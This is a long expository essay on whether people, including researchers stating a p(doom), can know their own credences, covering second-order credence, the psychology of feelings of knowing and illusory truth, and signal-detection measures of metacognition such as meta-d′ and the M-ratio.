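Ida and Callum could work out their credences by averaging the possible chances, but only if they already knew some of their other credences. Ida thinks the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which averages to 0.5. The weights in that average are her credences about which coin she has, and transparency was supposed to explain how she knows them.

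The coin example doesn't refute Dogramaci's version, because he never relied on objective chances. He says that someone who knows a coin favours one side, but not which, can properly say that there is half a chance of heads and thereby express a credence of 0.5. Tang would have to object that this isn't transparency. By Tang's definition it isn't, but that seems a fairly small concession. A researcher who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is will still think about computer systems, companies and governments, and will still end up with words that other people can treat as a report of their opinion. Tang's argument does show that thinking about the world doesn't explain the last step, where the researcher's opinion comes out as "10%" and not as "unlikely".

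People with a p(doom) are often in Callum's position too. A researcher may think that the existing arguments, properly understood, would make catastrophe either very probable or very improbable, and say 10% because they can't tell which. They are then honestly reporting their credence, but not what they think the evidence supports.

### Doubting one's own credence

If people know their credences by interpreting their own words or by some other fallible method, they should sometimes doubt the results. A researcher might be 90% sure that their credence in catastrophe is 10%. This is a second-order credence, a credence about a credence. Roush writes such states as P(P(q) = x) = y, where P stands for the person's credences. This means that the person has credence y that their credence in q is x.

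Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, starts from a worry of Hume's about what happens when people doubt their judgements of their own credences. Someone may have a credence of 0.95 in a proposition p and judge that this is their credence, without being certain of that judgement. According to Parent, a standard rule for revising beliefs then lowers their credence in p below 0.95.

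To work through one step, suppose that the person is 90% sure that their credence is 0.95 and thinks that otherwise it is 0.75. Suppose also that they trust whichever credence they turn out to have. The rule weights each possibility by how likely they think it is:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.855 + 0.075 = 0.93

Their credence in p has fallen by two percentage points, although they have learned nothing about p. They can then doubt their second-order credence too. If they come to think they should be only 88% sure that their credence was 0.95, the same calculation gives 0.926. Parent worries that fourth- and fifth-order doubts could lower their credence in p further.

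The credence falls in this example only because the alternative is lower than 0.95. If the person thought their credence might equally well be 0.93 or 0.97, the average would stay at 0.95. Doubt also can't lower every credence, because a lower credence in p means a higher credence in not-p. Suppose a researcher is 90% confident that humanity will survive, is 90% sure that this is their credence, and suspects that they may really be only 70% confident. Averaging would lower their confidence in survival to 88% and raise their p(doom) from 10% to 12%. Multiplying each credence by 0.9 to allow for the doubt would give 81% for survival and 9% for catastrophe, which add up to 90% rather than 100%.

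After the revision, the person has a credence of 0.93 in p but may still be 90% sure that their credence is 0.95. They changed their credence to fit their opinion of what it was, and the change made that opinion false.

Some philosophers avoid all this by rejecting second-order credences. Parent thinks Lewis's Principal Principle rules this out. The principle says, roughly, that if you know the objective chance of something, your credence in it should equal that chance.

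Parent offers a partial solution. He describes circumstances in which a person has reason to be completely certain of their credence, which would prevent the erosion. Suppose someone reflexively says "The probability of p is n." Parent holds that, by psychological law, such an utterance expresses the speaker's own judgement. If the speaker is rational, the Principal Principle requires their credence in p to be n as well. Anyone who notices themselves saying it therefore has a reason to assign a credence of 1 to the claim that their credence in p is n.

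This may work for a quick answer to a simple question, but it is harder to apply to p(doom). A researcher who has given the same figure in ten interviews can say "10%" by reflex whether or not it still matches their opinion. They could also doubt whether the answer really was a reflex, or whether they were being rational at the time. Either doubt would bring their second-order credence below 1, and even at 0.99 some of the erosion would return.

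### Trusting the credence one has

The worked example assumed that the person trusts whatever credence they turn out to have. Philosophers write this assumption as P(q | P(q) = n) = n, meaning that your credence in q, supposing that your credence in q is n, should be n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* calls this principle Synchronic Reflection or Self-Respect, and reports that many philosophers treat it as a requirement of rationality. The principle isn't a tautology, although it sounds like one, but it does follow for anyone whose credences obey the probability axioms and who has perfect knowledge of those credences.

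If a person obeys Self-Respect and the axioms, their credence in p must equal the average of the credences they think they might have. So the person with a credence of 0.95 and an average of 0.93 has broken one of the rules before revising anything. They could fix this by lowering their credence in p, as the erosion argument assumes, or equally well by correcting their opinion about what their credence is.

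Self-Respect also seems wrong for people with good reason to doubt their own judgement. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who diagnoses an embolism and then realises that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She is sure what her credence in the diagnosis is, but doubts whether it is the right one to have. If it is 90%, she should presumably think that this is too high, so her credence in the embolism given that she is 90% confident of it ought to be less than 90%.

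One coherent way to describe her is to compare her credence with that of an ideally rational doctor in the same situation. She can know that her own credence is 90%, think that the ideal doctor's would be 70%, and lower hers to match. A researcher could likewise know that their p(doom) is 10% and suspect that a better thinker with the same evidence would say 3%. Introspection wouldn't help the researcher find out what that thinker would say, because that thinker's credence isn't in the researcher's mind.

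Ignorance of one's credences is a different failing, and Roush denies that it is irrational. In the usual argument that it is irrational, a researcher's credence in catastrophe is 10%, but they are only 80% sure of that. They should be willing to sell, for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if their credence is 10%. Since it is, they are bound to lose 20 cents. Roush replies that this is no more a sure loss than betting against heads when a coin has already landed heads under someone's hand. The researcher's credence could have been something else, and for all they knew it was. They lost money because they didn't know a fact that happened to be about themselves.

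### Whether there is a precise credence to find

Everyone so far has assumed that the researcher has a credence to be right or wrong about. Kaplan (1989), in *Bayesianism without the Black Box*, argues that if we trust introspection, scientists don't have the degrees of confidence that Bayesian philosophers of science attribute to them. Bayesians usually reply, much as Ramsey did, that the theory describes how investigators are disposed to act, not how convinced they feel, so it doesn't matter that they can't find the numbers by introspection. Kaplan rejects this reply, including the version that uses a set of numbers instead of a single one, and proposes a form of Bayesianism that accepts the evidence of introspection.

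The people Kaplan criticises could reply that someone's opinion about their own credence may be vaguer than the credence itself. A researcher could have a credence of exactly 10% but be aware only that it is low. Failing to find a precise number by introspection wouldn't then show that there was none.

But this only makes hidden precision possible. To show that the researcher's credence is 10% and not merely low, someone would need evidence from elsewhere. The natural source is behaviour, but Dogramaci argued that behaviour doesn't determine credences unless we assume that they obey the axioms. Behaviour is also unusually hard to interpret in the case of extinction. Kaplan's position requires fewer assumptions, since it doesn't attribute to researchers a precision that neither their introspection nor their choices reveal.

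Kaplan's second reason for doubting precise credences doesn't depend on introspection. Kaplan (2010) objects in *In defense of modest probabilism* that orthodox theorists demand a precision that a person's evidence often doesn't justify. So even a researcher who could tell by introspection that their credence was exactly 10% might have no good reason to hold that credence rather than 8% or 13%.

Dogramaci can accept much of this, since he allows that ordinary speech can express an imprecise credence. One of his examples, taken from Swanson, is a speaker who says it is between two and three times likelier that it rained than that it snowed. A researcher could likewise say that survival is between four and nineteen times as likely as catastrophe. If the two probabilities add up to 1, that is a p(doom) of between 5% and 20%. The researcher will probably still say "10%" to an interviewer who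 wants a single figure.

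## The cues that produce a feeling of confidence

A researcher who can't find a precise credence by looking inward may still feel sure that 10% is about right. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied where such feelings come from. They mostly ask people trivia questions, because they can check the feeling against the correct answer.

Much of this work concerns the feeling of knowing, the sense that you know an answer you haven't yet recalled. Arango-Muñoz and Michaelian (2014), in *Epistemic feelings, epistemic emotions*, give the example of a quiz contestant who presses the buzzer before the answer comes to mind, trusting that it will.

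### Direct access or inference

Two small experiments in Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, showed that the feeling of knowing is fairly accurate. People who couldn't recall an answer predicted whether they would recognise it, and their predictions were better than chance. Hart thought that memory contains a monitor that directly detects whether an answer is stored. Koriat (1993), *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. Such a monitor would save people from searching their memory for things they had never learned.

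Koriat doesn't think there is such a monitor. On his accessibility model, people start searching for the answer and notice what comes to mind, such as a first letter, a similar name or the memory of a lesson. The more that comes to mind, and the more easily it comes, the stronger the feeling of knowing. People can't directly check whether these clues are right, so wrong clues strengthen the feeling too. The feeling is still usually accurate, but only because people tend to recall more correct than incorrect information about things they have learned.

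The two models make different predictions about questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. To find such questions, Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, asked 36 psychology students 95 general knowledge questions. Fourteen students gave a name for the first Roman emperor, but none gave the correct answer, Augustus. Only six gave an original family name for Bob Dylan, and all six correctly wrote Zimmerman.

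Koriat then tested another 30 students on 110 questions. When people gave an answer, it was usually right for 37 of the questions and usually wrong for another 37. Koriat matched these two sets of questions for how many answers people gave. The other 36 questions drew few answers, right or wrong. The students had five seconds to estimate their chance of picking the correct answer from two options, on a scale from 50% to 100%, and they took the two-option test later. Koriat left out any question that a student answered within the five seconds.

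| Questions that usually produce | Average estimate | Correct on the later test | Correlation between estimate and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Wrong answers | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

The students felt as sure about the deceptive questions in the second row as about the questions in the first. Among the deceptive questions, they did worse on those they felt surer about. If the feeling came from a monitor that detected stored answers, it should have been weaker for the deceptive questions.

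The earlier group of students had some sense of whether their answers were right. They gave themselves a 94.8% chance of recognising the answer when they had written down a right one, 84.2% when they had written a wrong one and 59.1% when they had written nothing. Koriat grants that this could support direct access, but suggests that the right answers simply came to mind more easily. Koriat also deliberately looked for deceptive questions, which are presumably much rarer in ordinary life, so the experiment is good evidence about what the feeling depends on but not about how often it misleads people.

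The feeling of knowing may well have a similar explanation to a researcher's felt certainty, even though the first is about an answer that is still missing and the second is about an estimate already made. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) describes a broad proposal, based on decades of memory research, that people's judgements of their own performance are inferences from cues, some helpful and some not.

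### Familiar questions and quick recall

One cue is how familiar the question is. Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later try to recall the second word of each pair from the first. Some of the first words were familiar because people had rated their pleasantness in an earlier task. In the first two experiments, this familiarity strengthened the feeling of knowing but didn't improve recall. When people had generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better, but their feeling of knowing was no stronger.

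Reder and Ritter similarly concluded, in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), that an early feeling of knowing isn't just partial recall of the answer. Koriat cites several other experiments in which making the question familiar strengthened the feeling but making the answer familiar didn't.

The amount people recall also affects their confidence. In Koriat's five-second experiment, the average estimate rose from 58.7% for questions that produced few answers to 72.3% for those that produced a moderate number and 80.7% for those that produced many. To check whether people simply knew more about the last group, Koriat went back to the 95 original questions and compared two sets of 37 that differed in how many answers they produced but not in the share of those answers that were right, about 54% in both. Students who had failed to answer still felt surer about the questions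 that produced more answers. They recognised the correct answer to these questions 50% of the time, compared with 44% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence that speed is a cue comes from Koriat's 1993 experiments, in which people memorised strings of letters and then reported as many as they could. Correct information came to mind faster than incorrect information, and the feeling of knowing was stronger when information came easily. Speed was therefore a useful cue in this task, even though people could not inspect their memories to see which letters were right.

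Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, fit familiarity and recall into one model. Familiarity has its effect early, and the amount recalled matters later, but only if the question seemed familiar enough to pursue.

### Easy reading and repetition

Psychologists call the ease with which people perceive, recall or understand something processing fluency. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied it by showing 229 students 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", in different colours on a white background. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at chance level, and the easy ones true more often.

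The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations, and it may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two new experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to judge them true. Contrary to an earlier study, it made no difference whether an easy-to-read statement came as a surprise after several hard ones. After combining their results with the published studies, they concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than people had thought.

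Repetition has a larger and much better established effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Ye, Attali and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak or negative results were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would seem truer than about 64% of new ones.

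The effect varied a good deal between studies:

| Studies in which | Average effect |
|---|---|
| People first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 |
| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| Something indicated at first that the statements were false | −0.18 |
| The statements were news headlines | 0.17 |
| Nobody could verify the statements | 0.31 |

These averages don't adjust for other differences between the studies, and the last comes from only 12 results, some of them for meaningless sentences. But the difference between passive reading and judging truth remained when Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) also found that repeating advertising claims had no effect on people who had processed them with accuracy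 in mind.

A truth rating is closer to felt likelihood than to felt certainty, because it concerns the statement and not the person's judgement of it. But repetition also makes people more confident in their judgements of truth. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes research in which people encountered statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose most the second time.

### Confidence and the popular answer

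Koriat later developed the self-consistency model to explain how sure people feel of an answer they have already chosen. Someone choosing between two answers thinks of a few considerations, such as an association, a half-remembered fact or a hunch. They choose the answer that most of these considerations support, and feel more confident the larger the share that supports it. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations, so the popular answer is usually the one that most of the pool supports.

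Suppose that 70% of the considerations people might think of favour Sydney as the capital of Australia and 30% favour Canberra, the correct answer. If each person thinks of five at random, about 84% of people will find that most of theirs favour Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations will agree with that choice. The other 16% will choose Canberra, and on average 64% of their considerations will agree. The people who are wrong will therefore tend to feel surer than the people who are right, because confidence in this model depends only on how many of a person's considerations agree with their choice, whether or not the choice is correct.

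Koriat had found this pattern in 1976. He asked English speakers to guess the meaning of words from unrelated languages by choosing between possible translations. People were more confident when they chose the popular translation, whether or not it was correct. On words that most people got wrong, the wrong answers therefore came with more confidence than the right ones.

One result from the five-second experiment seems to count against the idea that agreement among clues matters. Students felt about as sure on deceptive questions that had produced four or more different wrong answers (78.4%) as on those that had produced three or fewer (77.5%). If conflicting clues weakened confidence, students should have felt less sure on the questions with more wrong answers. But the variety of answers across a group only indirectly measures the conflict in any one student's mind, and these students had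 little time to weigh the clues against each other. Agreement may matter more once someone has settled on an answer.

### Why fluency is often a good cue

Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach have argued that fluency is often a valid cue to truth, because people meet true statements more often than false ones, and repetition makes statements easier to process. For example, the question of Australia's capital has many wrong answers but only one right one, and people who know the right one correct those who don't. Someone who finds "Canberra" more familiar than "Perth" as the answer therefore has some reason to choose it.

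How strongly a feeling of familiarity supports a statement depends on how much more often true statements feel familiar than false ones. Suppose that 60% of true statements on some topic feel familiar to a person, but only 30% of false ones do. If they start with 50% credence in a statement, a feeling of familiarity should raise it to 67%. If 60% of false statements felt familiar too, their credence should stay at 50%. On a topic where the common belief is mistaken, familiarity could be evidence against a statement.

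Fluency is therefore not a valid cue when its source is unrelated to truth, such as the colour of the text or an advertiser's budget. People can sometimes adjust for this. In *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) taught people to associate ease with falsehood, although this was harder when the ease came from repetition than from colour contrast.

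Repetition can also mislead when all the repeats come from one source. Suppose a researcher starts with a p(doom) of 10%, and a colleague is twice as likely to endorse an argument for doom if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. One endorsement should raise the researcher's credence to 18%, and ten independent endorsements should raise it to 99%. But if nine of the ten colleagues are only repeating what the tenth told them, the credence should rise only to 18%.

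### A rehearsed forecast

These experiments mostly used trivia, foreign words, headlines and advertising claims, so applying their results to forecasts about AI is an inference. Reber and Unkelbach's defence of fluency seems weaker for such forecasts. Someone who gets a capital city wrong will probably be corrected eventually, but nobody can look up whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2036. So how often people repeat a forecast may depend more on how alarming, reassuring or well told it is.

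Suppose a researcher has spent years giving talks about how an AI system could escape from a laboratory and seize power. At first they had to work out each step, but now the story comes to mind at once. On Koriat's account of ease and amount of recall, this should make them feel that they know more about the question than they used to, even if they have learned nothing new since their first talk. The scenario may also feel more likely. If they had instead kept repeating the figure of 10%, they might feel more certain of that figure without the catastrophe feeling any more likely.

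Rehearsal might make arguments, as well as stories, more convincing. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea proposes that steps in reasoning come with a feeling of reliability, which makes a conclusion seem to follow from its premises. People can have this feeling about an invalid step. Shea infers that the feeling exists from research on other kinds of thinking, and doesn't claim that an experiment has demonstrated it for arguments. If he is right, and if practice strengthens the feeling, a bad step could come to seem sound through repetition.

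A community's shared arguments could raise confidence in another way. If its members have read the same essays and discussed the same thought experiments, the considerations that occur to each member will mostly support the same conclusion. Under the self-consistency model, each should then feel confident, and might take the others' confidence as further support. The same would happen in a group whose members all think of extinction as science fiction. The two groups could be equally sure of opposite conclusions, so how strongly their members feel would not help decide which group is right.

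These effects may be small. Researchers who ask whether a claim is true when they first hear it should be less affected by repetition, although Ye and colleagues report that this protection seems to disappear after about two days. Since the second encounter with a claim apparently has the largest effect, hearing it in a hundredth talk may add very little confidence.

Ease can also come from expertise. Someone who has studied AI systems for years will recall relevant facts quickly because they know many of them, and they can't tell from the feeling of confidence whether it came from knowledge or rehearsal. The researcher could instead list what they have learned since they last changed their estimate, including any objections they have found and answered. If they feel much surer than they did then and the list is nearly empty, rehearsal is probably the better explanation.

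## Measuring whether confidence tracks accuracy

A psychologist can test whether feeling sure goes with being right by asking someone many questions with known answers and recording how sure they are of each response. The results can show that the person is too confident on average, or that they are no more confident when right than when wrong.

Suppose three people each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

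| Person | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 57% |
| Carla | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Asha is overconfident by 20 percentage points and Ben is underconfident by 13. Carla is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of the answers she gave with 70% confidence are right. But only Ben's confidence helps anyone pick out the right answers. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency towards high or low confidence, and metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Ben has a large bias and perfect sensitivity, while Carla has no bias and no sensitivity. The students who answered Koriat's deceptive questions had both a bias and poor sensitivity.

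Guggenmos (2022), in *Reverse engineering of metacognition*, warns that random errors in people's confidence ratings can look like a bias towards overconfidence on hard questions. On a scale from 50% to 100%, for example, someone who is only guessing should answer 50%, so any error in their rating must be upward.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

An obvious way to measure sensitivity is to score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, score each confidence report 1 for "sure" and 0 for "not sure", and correlate the two sets of scores. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that this correlation can mislead because it also depends on how readily a person says "sure". Someone shy or modest may hardly ever say it, even when they can tell their good answers from their bad ones. The rank correlation that memory researchers often use has the same problem.

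The same person will also seem to have less insight into their own answers on a hard task than on an easy one, because people guess more on hard tasks and nobody can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. To correct for this, psychologists need to know how well confidence could track accuracy at best, given how well the person does the task.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory provides a standard for judging whether confidence tracks accuracy. For example, a listener might hear many short bursts of static, half of which contain a faint tone. After each burst, the listener says "tone" or "no tone", and then "sure" or "not sure". Deciding whether there was a tone is the type-1 task, a judgement about the world. Rating confidence is the type-2 task, a judgement about the listener's own answer.

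The theory assumes that each burst produces an internal response whose strength varies even when the sound doesn't. For bursts without a tone, the strength follows a bell curve. Bursts with a tone produce a second bell curve of the same width, centred at a higher strength. The better the listener can hear the tone, the further apart the curves are. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The listener says "tone" whenever the response is above a certain level, called the criterion.

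Experimenters can't observe the internal responses, but they can work out d′ from the answers. The hit rate is the share of bursts with a tone to which the listener says "tone", and the false-alarm rate is the share of bursts without one to which they say it. In Maniscalco and Lau (2014), *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, the formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

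where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 84% of the curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre, so z(84%) is about 1. A listener with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

The formula separates how well the listener hears from how reluctant they are to say "tone". Suppose this listener becomes more reluctant and raises the criterion by one standard deviation. The hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 2.3%. The listener gets 74% of the answers right instead of 84%, but d′ is still 0 − (−2) = 2 because their hearing hasn't changed.

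### From d′ to meta-d′

The confidence reports can be treated in a similar way. A type-2 hit is a right answer that the listener calls "sure", and a type-2 false alarm is a wrong answer that the listener calls "sure". Psychologists have tried putting the rates of these into the formula for d′, but Fleming and Lau point out that the formula requires two bell curves of equal width, and the responses behind right and wrong answers can't have that shape if the type-1 responses do.

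Maniscalco and Lau instead ask how an ideal observer would behave, meaning someone who bases their confidence on exactly the evidence that produced their answer. Take a listener with a d′ of 2 and put zero halfway between the two curves, so that they are centred at −1 and 1. If the listener has no bias towards either answer, they say "tone" for any response above 0. Responses far from 0 are the most trustworthy, so suppose that the listener says "sure" when the response is above 1 or below −1. When there is a tone:

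1. The response is above 0 on 84.1% of bursts, and the listener is right.
2. It is above 1 on 50% of bursts, so the listener is sure of 50/84.1, or 59%, of their right answers.
3. It is below 0 on 15.9% of bursts, and the listener is wrong.
4. It is below −1 on 2.3% of bursts, so the listener is sure of 2.3/15.9, or 14%, of their wrong answers.

The figures are the same when there is no tone, because the two curves mirror each other.

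A second listener hears equally well but is sure of 59% of their right answers and 26% of their wrong ones. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would never produce these rates, but one with worse hearing, and a d′ of 1.4, could. The curves for this observer are centred at −0.7 and 0.7. If they say "sure" for responses above 0.83 or below −0.83, they will be sure of 44.8/75.8, or 59%, of their right answers and 6.3/24.2, or 26%, of their wrong ones. A person's meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would show that person's type-2 rates, so the second listener's meta-d′ is about 1.4.

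Because meta-d′ and d′ have the same units, one can be divided by the other. The result, meta-d′/d′, is the M-ratio, which psychologists use as a measure of metacognitive efficiency. The second listener's M-ratio is 1.4/2 = 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this as losing 30% of the evidence behind the answers when rating confidence. The loss makes a fairly small practical difference here, as the expected results for 1,000 bursts show:

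| | M-ratio of 1 | M-ratio of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right and sure | 500 | 500 |
| Right but not sure | 341 | 341 |
| Wrong but sure | 23 | 41 |
| Wrong and not sure | 136 | 118 |
| Share right when sure | 96% | 92% |
| Share right when not sure | 72% | 74% |

The theory also shows how badly a plain correlation can mislead. All of the following listeners are ideal observers with an M-ratio of 1:

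| Listener | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 2, says "sure" beyond ±1 | 59% | 14% | 0.33 |
| Harder task: d′ of 1, says "sure" beyond ±1 | 45% | 22% | 0.22 |
| More cautious: d′ of 2, says "sure" beyond ±2 | 19% | 1% | 0.18 |

Both listeners make perfect use of what they hear, but an experimenter who looked only at the correlations might conclude that the cautious listener had about half the self-knowledge of the first.

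An M-ratio can also be higher than 1. Fleming describes evidence that people keep processing what they have seen or heard after they answer, which is how someone can realise a moment too late that they pressed the wrong button. Their confidence rating can then draw on evidence they hadn't yet processed when they answered. The cause of a low M-ratio can't be identified from the ratio alone. The person may have lost evidence between answering and rating their confidence, or may have kept changing how sure they had to be before calling themselves "sure".

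### Typical scores

People's confidence is usually informative but not ideal. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos 2021) uses data on 6,912 people from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. Among those who gave at least 400 answers and did clearly better than chance, the median M-ratio was about 0.8, but 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had M-ratios above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 answers per person, 4% were negative and 10% were above 1.5. Guggenmos calls such values unrealistically extreme, and many of them are probably noise, since they are more common when there are fewer answers.

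Average M-ratios also differ between tasks, and not always in the same direction. *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency* reports a mean of 1.08 for a visual task and 0.73 for a memory task. The memory scores had a standard deviation of 0.81, which is larger than their mean. In another experiment, which compared four tasks, people had higher M-ratios for memory than for vision. So no single number seems to describe how well people know when they are right.

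### Whether the ability carries over to other tasks

Evidence is mixed on whether people who are good at telling when they are right on one subject are also good at it on others. If they were, a psychologist could test a researcher on trivia and then know how far to trust the researcher's confidence about AI.

The experiment with four tasks is the most encouraging. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults in Grenoble 40 questions in each task. They remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles contained more dots, and rearranged short strings of letters and numbers while adding up the numbers. Participants chose between two answers to each question, then rated their confidence. Correlations in M-ratio between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and five of the six were clearly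 above zero.

These correlations come from a statistical model that estimates everyone's scores together and allows for the noise in each. When Mazancieux and colleagues calculated each person's M-ratios separately, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25. With 40 questions per task, individual scores are so noisy that they could easily hide a real relationship, and the team's simulations suggested that the model was more accurate. But the team had originally planned a different analysis, and they say the experiment should be repeated with more questions.

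Other results are weaker. In *Psychiatrically relevant signatures of domain-general decision-making and metacognition in the general population*, 473 people did two tasks, and their M-ratios on the two tasks correlated at 0.09. *Intention offloading* reports a correlation between two perceptual tasks, but none between either of them and a memory task.

*Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most relevant study for opinions about AI, because it compared two areas of factual knowledge as well as vision and memory for recent events. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and adjusted the difficulty of the questions to each person. Up to 15–20% of the variation in metacognition was common to different domains, a correlation of about 0.4. To their surprise, the lowest correlation was between the two trivia tasks, one about nutrition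 and one about the world economy, although these looked alike and were equally hard. So someone who knows when to trust their answers about nutrition may be a poor judge of their answers about economics. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher who can tell which of their experiments will work could be a poor judge of their opinions about how governments will respond to AI.

People's general tendency to feel sure carries over from one task to another much better than their M-ratio does. In the study of 473 people, overall confidence correlated at 0.52 between tasks, against 0.09 for the M-ratio, though part of the difference may be that overall confidence is easier to measure. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* also reports a close correlation between people's confidence in perception and memory tasks, after the experimenters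 had adjusted the tasks so that everyone got about 72% right. Someone who sounds very sure about AI may therefore tend to sound sure about most things.

Metacognitive efficiency may still be related to how people hold opinions outside the laboratory. Fleming cites studies in which it predicted how dogmatic people were about politics and climate change, but this relationship doesn't show whose opinions were correct.

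### Rahnev's test of 17 measures

Psychologists had mostly assumed that their measures of metacognition worked. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 of them on six large datasets.

Rahnev first checked whether each of the 17 measures responded to metacognition. He took real confidence ratings and altered a few, lowering the rating by one point for some right answers and raising it by the same amount for some wrong ones. Any valid measure should then give a lower score, and all 17 did. In one dataset, altering 2% of the ratings lowered the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% lowered it to 0.72.

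He then examined whether the scores changed for the wrong reasons, and whether people got similar scores on different days. The table shows some of the results. The two middle columns give the size of the change in standard deviations, so a value near 0 is best. Reliability, calculated from 400 answers per day, runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Measure | Change when the task is easier | Change when people give higher ratings | Reliability between days |
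|---|---|---|---|
| Plain correlation | 1.34 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Rank correlation (gamma) | 2.95 | −0.61 | 0.71 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 1.81 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

The simple measures and meta-d′ all rise steeply when the task gets easier. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removes nearly all of this effect but overcorrects slightly. Guggenmos had found a similar overcorrection in the Confidence Database, where the M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each extra unit of d′.

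But the M-ratio is much less reliable from day to day, at only 0.42 with 400 answers and 0.23 with 100. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor. The simple measures look better, but Rahnev suspects this is largely because they also reflect how good people are at the task, which changes little between days. The reliability data come from a single experiment that tested 70 people on six days, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Fleming, citing earlier studies, had described the reliability of metacognitive efficiency as moderate.

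Scores agree far better within a session than between sessions. When Rahnev compared scores from people's odd-numbered and even-numbered answers, the correlation averaged 0.86 with 100 answers but only 0.42 with 50, so he recommends at least 100 answers per person. Guggenmos recommends 400, after finding correlations of 0.6 or less in studies with fewer. Rahnev thinks Guggenmos's figures were lower because many of those studies mixed conditions.

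Even with low reliability, the M-ratio is useful for comparing conditions. An experimenter can test the same people rested and tired to learn whether tiredness lowers the M-ratio, without having to rank them. But someone deciding which of two AI researchers has the more trustworthy confidence would need a ranking, and one based on a single day's M-ratios could easily be different the next day.

### Criticism of the M-ratio and measures based on information

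*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) shows by simulation that the M-ratio requires a theory of how confidence arises, though it was popular partly because it seemed not to. The simulated people rated their confidence in one of six ways, and in only one of these was the M-ratio unaffected by task performance and by people's standards for answering and for saying "sure". In that model, confidence is based on a fresh sample of evidence, separate from the evidence for the answer, and this sample can never favour the rejected answer. Under the other five, the M-ratio could change when metacognition hadn't, and the error ranged from negligible to very large.

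It therefore matters whether the favourable model fits people. In a conference talk, *A Comprehensive Comparison of Static Models of Perceptual Confidence*, Rausch compared it with ten alternatives on data from 13 experiments. In every experiment, at least one alternative fitted better. In several visual tasks, the best-fitting models assumed that people combine the evidence for their answer with a separate impression of how reliable that evidence is. When people judged numbers of dots, the evidence for the answer was enough to explain their confidence. Rausch concludes that the field's reliance on the M-ratio is "misplaced".

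This seems a little too strong, because a measure can work reasonably well even if the model behind it isn't the best available, and Rahnev found only a small effect of difficulty in real data. But he tested just a few tasks. If people form confidence differently in different tasks, as Rausch's results suggest, a single correction for difficulty probably won't work for all of them. When two groups differ in both M-ratio and accuracy, the difference in M-ratio may not reflect metacognition at all.

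One response is to model the whole process. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* includes software that separately estimates the noise and bias in how people read their own evidence and in how they report their confidence. This replaces a hidden assumption with explicit ones, which could also be wrong.

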